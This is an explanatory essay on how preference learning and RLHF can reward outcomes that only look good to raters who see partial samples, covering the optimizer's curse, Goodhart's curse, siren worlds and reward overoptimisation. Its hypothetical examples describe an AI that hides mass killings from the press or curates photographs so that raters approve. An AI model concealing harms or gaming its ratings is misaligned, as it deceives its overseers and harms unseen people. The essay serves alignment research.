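# How an AI that learns from selected examples can come to favour outcomes that only look good

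## Judging a world from the pictures an AI selects

Preference learning is a family of methods for teaching an AI system what people value. It is hard to write a rule for good behaviour in any task much more complex than a board game, so designers collect people's ratings or choices, fit a model to them, and train the system to score well under that model. This kind of training shapes much of how chat assistants respond.

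The method has a weakness even when the raters are careful and the model is well trained. Raters hardly ever see the whole outcome. They see photographs, a summary, a log or a news report, and they rate how good the outcome looks in that material. If the material leaves out something terrible, the ratings won't reflect it. An AI that becomes very good at earning such ratings may come to favour outcomes that only look good.

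### From outcome to policy

In this example, an AI drafts plans for a country of 1,000 districts. A plan's outcome is the state of every district after the plan is carried out, including whatever nobody photographs. The rater (the person whose judgements the AI learns from) cannot visit every district, so she gets a sample, the part of the outcome she sees, say ten photographs. Her rating is either a number or a choice between two sets of photographs. Once the designers have enough ratings, they train a reward model, which takes in a plan or a sample and predicts how the rater would judge it. Then they adjust the AI's policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, until the plans it picks score highly on the reward model.

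From that point the reward model scores plans in the rater's place, and it can score millions that no person will ever look at. Designers often repeat the process several times. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of this process, explains that a learned model of better and worse is accurate only where it has applicable data, so the questions to the raters have to change as the system learns to do new things.

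The last step is often reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and a numerical reward strengthens whatever scored well. The whole procedure is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of written posts. The policy produced candidate summaries, people picked the better of two, and the reward model learned from their picks. Labelers preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those from a model with 12 billion that had learned only by imitating examples. They also preferred the smaller model's summaries to ones written by people.

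The labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged on the maximum length the set-up allowed. Sloppy labelling is an unlikely explanation. According to a summary of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI hired a few contractors at a flat hourly rate and worked hard to align their judgements with the researchers' own. OpenAI points out that whether a longer summary is worse depends on its purpose, so this is not a clear case of summaries looking good without being good. It does show that training can take a mild preference among raters to an extreme.

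### True value and estimated value

The true value of an outcome is how good the rater would judge it to be with all the relevant facts and time to weigh them. Its estimated value is how good she judges it to be from the sample. Write $V(o)$ for the true value of an outcome $o$, $s$ for the sample she gets from it, and $\hat{V}(s)$ for her estimate. The overestimate is then

$$\hat{V}(s) - V(o).$$

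*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes standard value learning in similar notation. A person reveals their value function $V$ through behaviour, and the AI forms its own version, $V'$, which it maximises. In the districts example, the behaviour is the rating, which depends on the photographs. So a $V'$ that fits the ratings perfectly is a copy of $\hat{V}$, and it matches $V$ only where the photographs give the rater enough information.

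The phrase "how she would judge it with all the facts" may not describe anything definite. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives nearly the same definition: the answer a person would give after being shown their biases and given all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Actual answers fall short of it because people have biases, lack expertise or cannot do the necessary computation, and sometimes because the right answer depends on the customs of a particular community. As a caution about this definition, the paper cites the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a human being as a perfectly rational core inside an error-prone shell. If there is no such core, removing the errors may not leave one clear answer.

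John Wentworth takes this doubt further in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Most of what people value consists of latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy or a smile is sincere. More photographs would not always settle such questions, because two situations can look alike but differ in the respect that matters. Some things people value may not even exist, and it is unclear what an AI should do for somebody who cares about the happiness of ghosts. As Wentworth says, an estimate can be wrong only to the extent that there is a real value for it to differ from. This is a serious difficulty in the case of ghosts, but much less of one in the case of a massacre, because it either took place or did not, and the rater would condemn it if she knew.

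### Who chooses the sample

A random draw gives every district the same chance of being photographed, whereas the content of a curated sample depends on a choice by someone, possibly the AI. That choice can affect the sample at three points, and a safeguard at one may have no effect at the others.

Designers can curate before the AI has done anything, by picking the training examples. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) retells a parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed on new ones. Its makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Soares expects the same mistake with values, where it would be harder to notice and more dangerous. A training set might rate happy people high and suffering people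 low, but include no mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, rated worthless, because the point seems too obvious to need an example. The simplest pattern in the data may then be that human-shaped things proclaiming their happiness are valuable, in which case the dolls would score as well as the people.

The AI's own actions can also change what gets recorded. Even if the sampling procedure is fixed and honest, with the same ten cameras or the same newspaper every morning, a policy can still change the rating by changing what happens in front of the cameras. A mild example is repainting a street because it is on an inspector's route. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between Eli Tyre and Wentworth, contains an extreme one. Wentworth imagines an AI whose learned target amounts to a person looking at a few snapshots of the world from certain places at certain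 times. With enough power, such an AI would perfect the view from those places and use the rest of the universe in whatever way served that view.

In other set-ups the AI picks what to show. It assembles the photographs, writes the report on its own work, or selects the log lines that a supervisor will read. It can leave out something important without trying to hide it. In Wentworth's essay, the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. It has not yet learned that people care about mass graves, so it has no reason to include a picture of one.

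Tyre proposes a partial solution. The designers could gather a fixed set of descriptions from sources such as fiction and news reports, have people score them once, and never feed the scores back to whatever produced the descriptions. The AI would then be unable to influence the samples. But Tyre notes that the scores still train a reward model, which the AI can learn to exploit much as it would have exploited the people. A fixed set also doesn't correct for anything the designers forgot to include.

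### The news case

The clearest example of a policy that changes the record involves atrocities and the press, and dates back at least to Wentworth's essay. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds. Occasionally a picture shows mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, since that is how people mostly see such images. People rank those worlds low. In many other worlds the killing continues but no picture shows it, and people rank those worlds about as high as peaceful ones.

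The rule "people dislike worlds with mass killings" predicts some of these rankings but fails on the unreported killings, because people did not mark those worlds down. The rule "people dislike worlds with mass killings in the news" predicts all of them. The better a learner predicts ratings, the more strongly it will therefore favour the rule about the news. In the 2023 dialogue, Tyre and Wentworth discuss a general form of this point by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute where Soares wrote his paper. Yudkowsky's point is that the best predictive account of people's answers includes their systematic errors.

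An AI that maximises such ratings can keep atrocities off the screen by preventing them or by preventing anyone from reporting them, and both earn the same rating. *The pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement of Wentworth's essay, describes the AI as learning that suffering is acceptable as long as the human cannot see it.

Since the atrocities themselves don't affect the rating, the choice between preventing them and hiding them depends on what else the rater can see. Suppose that preventing the killings takes money and soldiers from other districts, leaving visible shortages there, while closing a road to journalists takes almost none. Then hiding the killings scores higher than preventing them. In a country with a large and stubborn press, censorship could take more resources than prevention, and the same ratings would push the AI towards prevention. The killings would really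 be prevented, but only because censorship took more resources, and an AI that found a way to censor with fewer would switch to it.

### A thousand districts, ten photographs

Some numbers make it possible to see which part of the trouble comes from small samples, which from the form of the ratings and which from curation. Let plan A make each of the 1,000 districts worth 6. Plan B makes 990 of them worth 7 and the other ten, where there are atrocities, worth −1,000 each. The true value of plan B, as an average per district, is

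$$\frac{990 \times 7 + 10 \times (-1000)}{1000} = -3.07.$$

Anyone who knew all this would choose A. But the rater gets one photograph from each of ten districts, and she judges each photograph correctly.

Start with districts drawn at random. The chance that all ten photographs miss every atrocity is 990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 981/991, or about 90.4%. The possible samples of plan B look like this:

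| Atrocity districts among the ten | Chance | Average mark for the sample | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 7 | B |
| One | 9.2% | −93.7 | A |
| Two or more | 0.4% | −194.4 or lower | A |

If the rater gives numbers and the designers average them over many random samples, plan B gets the right score, −3.07, because the rare horrified ratings are extreme enough to outweigh all the contented ones. No single sample gives a figure close to this, and the average settles slowly (a hundred fresh samples still leave a standard error of about 3), but it is unbiased. The scale must go low enough to reflect how bad the atrocities are. If the lowest possible rating is 1, each atrocity gets a 1, plan B averages 6.94, and it beats plan A.

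Asking raters to choose between plans A and B fails even when the samples are random and the raters are honest. Designers often ask for choices because people find it easier to compare two things than to score them on a consistent scale. Plan A's photographs always average 6. Plan B's average 7 about nine times in ten, so B wins about 90% of the comparisons. A rater who sees a massacre in B's photographs picks A, but her vote counts the same as another rater's vote for slightly nicer streets.

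A standard reward model turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that B beats A depends on the difference between their scores $r_B$ and $r_A$:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}.$$

Setting the left side to 0.904 gives $r_B - r_A = \ln(0.904/0.096)$, or about 2.24. Plan B therefore scores higher, so a policy that maximises the score always picks it. More votes of the same kind would only make the estimate of 2.24 more precise.

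That calculation gives each plan a single score. A reward model could instead score the sets of photographs. It would then learn that a clean set from B beats a set from A, which beats a set with an atrocity in it, but not by how much. If a rater always ranks the sets the same way, her choices are the same whether the gap between two scores is 1 or 100, so a Bradley–Terry fit can't determine the size of the gaps.

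The problem is worse when the AI selects the photographs, and numerical ratings cannot fix it. If the AI picks all ten from the 990 good districts, every sample of plan B earns a 7, so the average is 7 however many samples people rate. This estimate exceeds the plan's true value by 10.07 points, and collecting more ratings does not shrink the gap. If people choose between the plans instead of rating them, B wins every time, and the fitted difference between the scores grows without limit.

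### What "under the radar" means

A failure is under the radar when the ratings contain no evidence of it. Suppose a plan C makes all 1,000 districts worth 7, with no atrocities anywhere. Curated photographs of plan B and any photographs of plan C would all be rated 7, so nobody could work out from the ratings which plan they came from. The usual check in machine learning is to hold back some of the data and see whether the model predicts it. The reward model would pass this check because the held-back ratings come from the same curated photographs, just as the program in the tank parable passed on held-back pictures taken in the same weather. Any evidence of the ten districts has to come from outside the sample.

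In the random case, by contrast, about 9.6% of the raters did see something dreadful. The single score difference of 2.24 does not show this, but a person who went through the individual ratings would find it.

It is easy to confuse this kind of failure with ordinary noise. Suppose that raters misjudge each photograph by a few points, too high as often as too low. Averaging takes care of that, whereas the error from curated photographs always points the same way and survives any amount of averaging. Yudkowsky, in *Goodness estimate biaser* (2016), uses that title for anything likely to make the actual goodness of an AI's plan systematically lower than the AI's estimate of it. (Noise can turn into a bias of this sort too, once a system picks the highest of many noisy estimates.)

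In the 2023 dialogue, Tyre asks why a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction should be a catastrophe. Wentworth replies that it would be fine if the model were only a little off everywhere, but he worries about a model that fits well in most places and is wildly wrong in some. In the district example, a reward model built from curated photographs of plan B is exactly right about 990 of the 1,000 districts. It is wrong by 1,007 points about each of the other ten, which is enough to rank a plan with ten atrocities above a plan with none.

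Bad values in the rater are a separate problem. The rater in this example abhors atrocities and gives −1,000 to any she sees. Replacing her with a wiser or kinder person who looks at the same ten photographs would change nothing. A perfect model of her judgement would not help either, because, as *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) observes, optimising with such a model would still find options that look good to people, which may not be good. Replacing her with somebody who sees all 1,000 districts would help. Tyre and Wentworth agree that all-knowing raters would roughly remove the problem, although Wentworth thinks the AI might still have come to aim at good ratings rather than good outcomes.

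The argument also holds for an AI with no hidden aims. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth expects deception to be the main way that training on human feedback goes wrong. He adds that the deception need not be intentional, because a process that keeps whatever looks right to people will produce systems that look right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* goes further and suggests that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best. Such a system could mislead people without concealing any belief.

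Researchers use the word "scheming" for an AI that has aims of its own and behaves well while it lacks an opportunity to act on them. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* counts an AI as scheming even if it never gets an opportunity for a takeover and cooperates forever, so the label depends on what the AI would do under other conditions. The AI that picks plan B, by contrast, may not be holding back any such aims. It does what its training rewarded, and it would pick plan A if the designers showed the rater the ten missing districts and retrained it on her new marks.

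## Why choosing the best-looking option favours mistaken estimates

Plan B looked better than plan A because somebody chose its photographs. But an AI that drafts plans rarely compares just two, and may search through thousands to find the one with the highest estimated value. Selecting plans this way makes the winning estimate too high, even if nobody has curated the evidence and each estimate is right on average. The chosen plan then turns out worse than estimated, which is often harmless. It becomes dangerous when the errors depend on how bad the options are, as they do when a plan can hide its flaws.

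### Disappointment without bias

Suppose an AI has 100 plans whose true values $V$ follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rater's estimate of each plan is

$$\hat{V} = V + X,$$

where the error $X$ is also normal with a mean of 0, has standard deviation $\sigma$, and has nothing to do with $V$. Errors point up as often as down, so no estimate is biased on its own.

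A plan can reach the top of the ranking by being good or by having a lucky error, and most winners have some of both. With normal distributions there is an exact rule for how much of an estimate to believe:

$$E[V \mid \hat{V}] = \frac{\hat{V}}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and the highest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If $\sigma = 1$, the top estimate averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. On average, half of any high estimate is then luck, so the plan behind the top one is worth about 1.77. If $\sigma = 3$, the top estimate averages about 7.9, but the plan is worth on average only a tenth of that, or about 0.8.

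| Plans searched | Standard deviation of the error | Average top estimate | Its average true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 11.0 |

Searching 10,000 plans instead of 100 makes the overestimate for the top plan bigger, but it also finds better plans. In this example, the top plan will nearly always turn out worse than estimated, but choosing it is still right because no other plan has a higher expected value.

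*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in the context of decision analysis, where firms rank projects by estimated value. In its simplest example, three options are each worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This gap widens with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2011) puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options.

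The curse weakens when one option really is better than the others, but the estimate can still be well off even when the choice is usually correct. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These results come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error in their original article. The article had put the overestimates at only 0.22 and 0.05.

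### Goodhart's curse

In the first example every plan had the same amount of noise, so correcting for it would divide all the estimates by the same number without changing their ranking. But raters usually know some kinds of outcome much better than others, and Yudkowsky points out that picking the highest estimate then favours the plans they know least about.

*Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good actions is usually about 12. Each bad action has about a 37% chance of beating that, so at least one of the five does so about 90% of the time. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore gives an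 average true value of about −17, compared with −5 for choosing at random.

Every estimate in that example is unbiased, yet choosing the action with the highest estimate is worse than choosing without looking at the estimates. This happens because the bad actions are the ones whose estimates have large errors. If the good actions had the noisy estimates instead, the highest estimate would nearly always belong to a good action.

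Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. According to Arbital, IBM once paid programmers per line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse guide to productivity than before. Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this law with the optimizer's curse. A powerful system that maximises a stand-in for people's values will tend to end up with the outcomes that the stand-in most overrates, because overestimates are over-represented among high scores.

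The curse belongs to a wider class that Yudkowsky calls goodness estimate biasers. A familiar example is a machine-learning system's score on its own training data, which overstates how good the system is because it has partly memorised the noise. Another is what he calls edge instantiation. A learned value function with a few gaps may do well in ordinary cases, but its maximum is an extreme case, where the gaps matter far more. Good behaviour on everyday plans is therefore over-optimistic evidence about the plan that scores highest.

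According to Arbital, nobody had worked out exactly when Goodhart's curse applies. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, gave an example where it has little effect. If two quantities are normally distributed and positively correlated, and only one can be observed, choosing the option with the highest observed value is the best way to get a high value of the other. The first example in this section works the same way.

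Arbital also describes an asymmetry between smiles and happiness. An AI that maximised smiles might fill space with microscopic smiley faces and produce no happiness. An AI that maximised happiness would produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though only a minute fraction of the number possible. The correlation between smiles and happiness among ordinary people would not reveal this asymmetry.

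### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong made an argument of this kind about choosing whole futures. He begins with a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its makers allow it only to design possible worlds and show them to human inspectors, with a plan for bringing each one about. If the inspectors approve a world, that world becomes real. The AI must do all of this honestly, so it can do evil only by choosing which worlds to show.

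The next premise is that the inspectors' criteria for judging a world are, even taken together, far simpler than a future universe. These criteria include the inspectors' values, the summaries they rely on, the leads they follow up and any cunning checks they think of. A clever enough designer could therefore satisfy every check and still have an enormous amount of room left for suffering. Armstrong calls the result a siren world.

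He then removes the AI from the argument. If a designer could come up with such a world, that world is possible, and a search through all possible worlds for the one that best passes inspection will find it without an evil designer.

Armstrong takes seriously the possibility that good worlds outnumber siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra machinery and it is probably easier to be happy than to fake it. But he thinks a search would also run into a second problem, which he calls marketing worlds. A marketing world ranks high because everything in it serves to impress the inspector, even though nobody has deliberately hidden any evil there. People in a really good world don't constantly announce their happiness in case somebody is watching. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for an inspector's highest score. One looks after free and happy people, and the other controls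 a population of convincing puppets. He expects the second to win because its puppets can do whatever scores best at every moment.

Some readers accepted that the best-looking world is probably not the best one, but objected that this doesn't make it bad. If appearance is the best available guide to value, the best-looking world is still the best bet. Even if appearance carried no information about value among the acceptable worlds, the best-looking one would on average be as good as an acceptable world picked at random.

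Armstrong replied that effort spent on looks has to come from somewhere. If people value apples and the inspectors count bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. He also brought in the size of the search. Suppose one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable, and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. A random draw of $10^{102}$ worlds contains about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren. A draw of $10^{121}$ contains about ten siren or marketing worlds, and one of those takes first place. (A reader replied that accepting the first adequate world would be safer than ranking a limited number, and Armstrong agreed.)

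The reply about rarity works only if siren and marketing worlds outrank every good world, which the readers doubted. The remark about bananas supports this assumption, at least where looking good and being good compete for the same resources. Without a connection like this between the two, the readers' objection stands.

### Noise that has nothing to do with value

The readers can prove their point when the errors are independent of true value and follow the same distribution for every plan. If one plan's true value rises while its error and the rival plans stay fixed, its estimate rises by the same amount, so its chance of coming first cannot fall. Better plans therefore win at least as often as worse ones, and the average winner is at least as good as the average plan, however extreme the errors are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on the mathematics of flawed measures, contains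 no theorem about infinitely bad outcomes because none holds under its independence assumption.

However, the chosen option may be no better than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on the tails of the error distribution, which describe how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

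In one model of optimisation, the system keeps only the options whose estimate exceeds a threshold and picks among those. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true values, true values have much lighter tails, and a few regularity conditions hold. Then, as the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining options falls back to the average of all options. This happens because a very large sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is usually due to one very large term, which here is the error. If the probability of large errors instead falls faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

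In the heavy-tailed result, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, a great deal of optimisation achieves nothing, but it doesn't leave people worse off than they were with the untrained policy.

They prove a related result about the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty for moving far from the model that training started with. Designers measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

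$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when the new policy $P$ behaves exactly like the base model $Q$ and grows as $P$ makes rare outputs common. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn as much reward as one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

Suppose the base model produces an output with an error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and we change the model so that one output in 100,000 has an error above a million. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.0003. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. If the true value of the base model's outputs is light-tailed, its average hardly changes at a divergence of 0.0003, so nearly all the extra reward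 is error.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, in which case true value could grow too. They note that capping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but a cap can cause other problems. For example, capped rewards give a stock-trading system no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. The minimum rating of 1, which let plan B beat plan A, was a similar limit.

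### Errors that grow with the harm

Harder selection can therefore do harm only if the errors depend on true value. Such errors can still be unbiased, as in the example of the ten actions. Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true value and are light-tailed, yet harder selection stops raising the true value of the chosen option. The highest estimates nearly all belong to options worth between −1 and 1, because only those can be overestimated.

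The limiting true value in this example is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. An option worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error to cross a high threshold than an option worth 0, and when errors have normal tails, options worth close to 1 increasingly dominate the selection as the threshold rises. Their conclusion still holds, because true value stops rising in either case. Selection can also do harm if the example is changed slightly so that only the options worth between −3 and −2 have errors. Selecting hard enough then leaves options worth about −2, while a random pick would average 0.

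The news case from the opening section has this kind of dependence in a much stronger form. Let prevention of the killings cost $p$ points of visible value and concealment cost $h$, and let hidden killings take $D$ points off the true value and nothing off the rating. If a country with neither killings nor any cost of avoiding them is worth $W$, the two policies compare like this:

| | Estimated value | True value |
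|---|---|---|
| Prevent the killings | $W - p$ | $W - p$ |
| Hide them | $W - h$ | $W - h - D$ |

The AI prefers hiding whenever $h < p$, and the overestimate is $D$. Worse killings therefore increase the error without ever lowering the rating. Plans A and B fit the table with $W = 7$, $p = 1$, $h = 0$ and $D = 10.07$.

Noise alone puts plan B ahead far less often than concealment does. If the rater sees everything in both plans, but her estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 3, plan B comes out ahead only about 1.6% of the time, because plan A is really better by 9.07 points. With curated photographs, plan B comes out ahead every time. Noise could often lift a plan like B to the top if there were roughly a million such plans and only ten good ones. Even then, the winner would be no worse than a plan drawn at random from all of them.

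The optimizer's curse explains why people should distrust the highest estimate, but not why an AI would hide a massacre. An AI would do that only if hiding the massacre were possible and easier than preventing it. Searching through more plans makes both conditions more likely to be met, because the system has more chances to find an easy way to hide something.

### What the ratings leave out

An AI can also do damage without concealing anything, by taking resources from things that don't affect its score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by $L$ attributes, all of which people want more of. The AI's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. A constraint represents limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value.

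Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and the designers tell it to maximise only revenue and engagement. Utility can rise at first, to as much as 20 if all four numbers reach 5 along the way. But revenue and engagement are maximised at about 7.1 each, which leaves diversity and well-being at zero and lowers the total to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculations, utility also rises, levels off and then falls, and it ends below its starting point for every possible pair of attributes.

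The first of two general theorems is that if the AI's optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. This need not be terrible, because that value might be tolerable. The second, stronger theorem is that for any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete objective ends below that level if the lowest possible value of at least one missing attribute is low enough.

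The theorem holds exactly when, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. This happens, for example, when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes, increasing any attribute takes some minimum amount of resources, and total utility and total resource use are each the sum of separate contributions from the attributes. No gain in revenue can then make up for an endless fall in well-being.

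Whether real cases meet these conditions depends mostly on whether lowering an attribute missing from the score always frees something for the attributes the score includes. Often it doesn't, because the missing attribute affects the others. A miserable community may click on fewer advertisements, and refugees from a district in revolt may flee to districts with cameras. Where such effects are strong, an AI looks after the missing attribute to raise its score, much as the AI facing a stubborn press prevents the killings. The theorem is most worrying for things that have little effect on anything the rater sees, such as conditions in a remote district with no road out.

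How bad the outcome can get also matters. The worst result of a content feed is perhaps boredom, but the lives of people in an unphotographed district can go very badly.

### Slightly wrong everywhere, or very wrong somewhere

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth argues that small errors in ratings are tolerable even when the ratings are maximised, because Goodhart problems are about generalisation rather than approximation.

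A short calculation bears him out. Suppose no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, and let $c$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $b$ the plan with the highest true value. Then

$$V(c) \ge \hat{V}(c) - \varepsilon \ge \hat{V}(b) - \varepsilon \ge V(b) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the plan's true value, the plan with the highest estimate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. This is true however many plans the AI searches and however the errors relate to true value, even if an adversary chose the errors. Normally distributed errors give no such guarantee because they have no maximum size, and a larger search tends to find larger ones.

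Tyre objects with an example from his own life. At twenty he decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards light books. He doubts that this counts as a failure to generalise, since the measure was just imperfect. But page count is far less accurate for light books in particular, and those are what he ended up reading, so the example fits Wentworth's account better than Tyre allows.

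Wentworth mentions some loopholes in his own rule. One is that an estimate can be badly wrong about a plan without causing trouble if the plan's estimated and true values are both low, because no one will pick it. So the ratings have to be accurate only about plans that could reach the top of the ranking, not about every possible atrocity. But plans whose atrocities are well hidden do reach the top.

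He also thinks human ratings are already very inaccurate in ordinary life. People who visit a theme park might spend 95% of their time in queues, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of what they remember. These figures are illustrative, but a visitor who rates the day from memory relies on a non-random sample of it.

### Measured curves

Researchers have seen estimated and true value diverge during training. OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries tested how far policies could be optimised against a reward model. The result is now old and comes from small models. The researchers trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths and had people judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's predictions of quality kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The most heavily optimised summaries were full of tripled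 question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves more systematically in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of the human raters, which let them check "true" quality at any point, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. In the simplest method, the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true score followed

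$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depending on the reward model. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls after that.

In the optimizer's curse with independent normal errors, the true value of the best-looking of $n$ options rises roughly in proportion to $d$ and never turns down, which matches the first term of the formula. The second term, $-\beta d^2$, needs another explanation. Heavy-tailed independent errors don't explain it, because they can bring true value back down only to where it started.

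Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous case, random strings scored by the larger model, was compatible with light tails. They then searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The best string they found scored 2.24, while the chat model's text averaged 0.33. Using that string for 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of more than 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence.

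A theorem by Kwa and colleagues rules out overoptimisation when errors are light-tailed and independent, yet overoptimisation happens. They conclude that the errors are probably not independent, and that answers which exploit the reward model's mistakes also tend to be worse. They leave other explanations open. A stronger search might find heavy tails, or OpenAI's reward models might have had them even though the open reward models did not. But dependence is the simplest explanation, and it fits the summaries, which included "pls halp", a phrase that doesn't belong in a good summary.

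These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its raters, or between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between the raters' judgments and true value. The measured curve turned down because people could see that the overoptimised summaries were bad. If training had instead produced summaries that read well but left out the most important fact in the post, people who saw only the summaries would have kept approving of them, and the curve would have continued to rise.

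## A formal model of raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of training with raters who see only part of what happened. They kept the usual theoretical assumptions about RLHF, except the assumption that raters see everything, and proved what training then favours. They also asked how much of a rater's true values a learner could recover, given the rater's beliefs about what she can't see.

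### States, observations and beliefs

In the model, an AI acts in an environment that passes through a sequence of states, $s = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$. Each state has a reward, and the true value of the whole sequence, called its return, is the sum

$$G(s) = R(s_0) + R(s_1) + \dots + R(s_T).$$

(Later rewards can count for less, but in the examples below they count in full.) The AI sees the states, but the rater sees only an observation of each one, and $o = O(s)$ is everything she sees of the sequence. This notation follows the paper, so $s$ now stands for the outcome and $o$ for the sample, the reverse of the first section.

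Several sequences can produce the same observations, so the rater has to guess which one happened. Her belief $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to the sequence $s'$ after seeing $o$. It need not be a sensible belief, and the main results hold for any probabilities that add up to 1. Her estimate of the value is the average return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

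In the district example, a rater who assumes ten pleasant photographs are typical believes every district is worth 7. For plan B with curated photographs, $G$ is −3.07 per district and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is 7.

When the rater compares two observations, the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to her two estimates, gives the probability that she picks $o$ over $o'$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the one she thinks is better. Otherwise, she is an ideal rater who cares about what really happened, has stable values and computes averages without mistakes. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't choose like this, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

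In the model, the raters' observations depend only on the state of the environment. That fits the news case, where closing a road changes what journalists can film, but it doesn't directly cover an AI that writes its own reports. An example is an AI that manages somebody's savings and tells the owner they are growing when they are shrinking.

### Why training maximises the estimate

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choice between two observations as a choice between the two full sequences. After enough comparisons, the designers know the probability $P$ that she prefers what she saw of $s$ to what she saw of $s'$. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference gives

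$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s').$$

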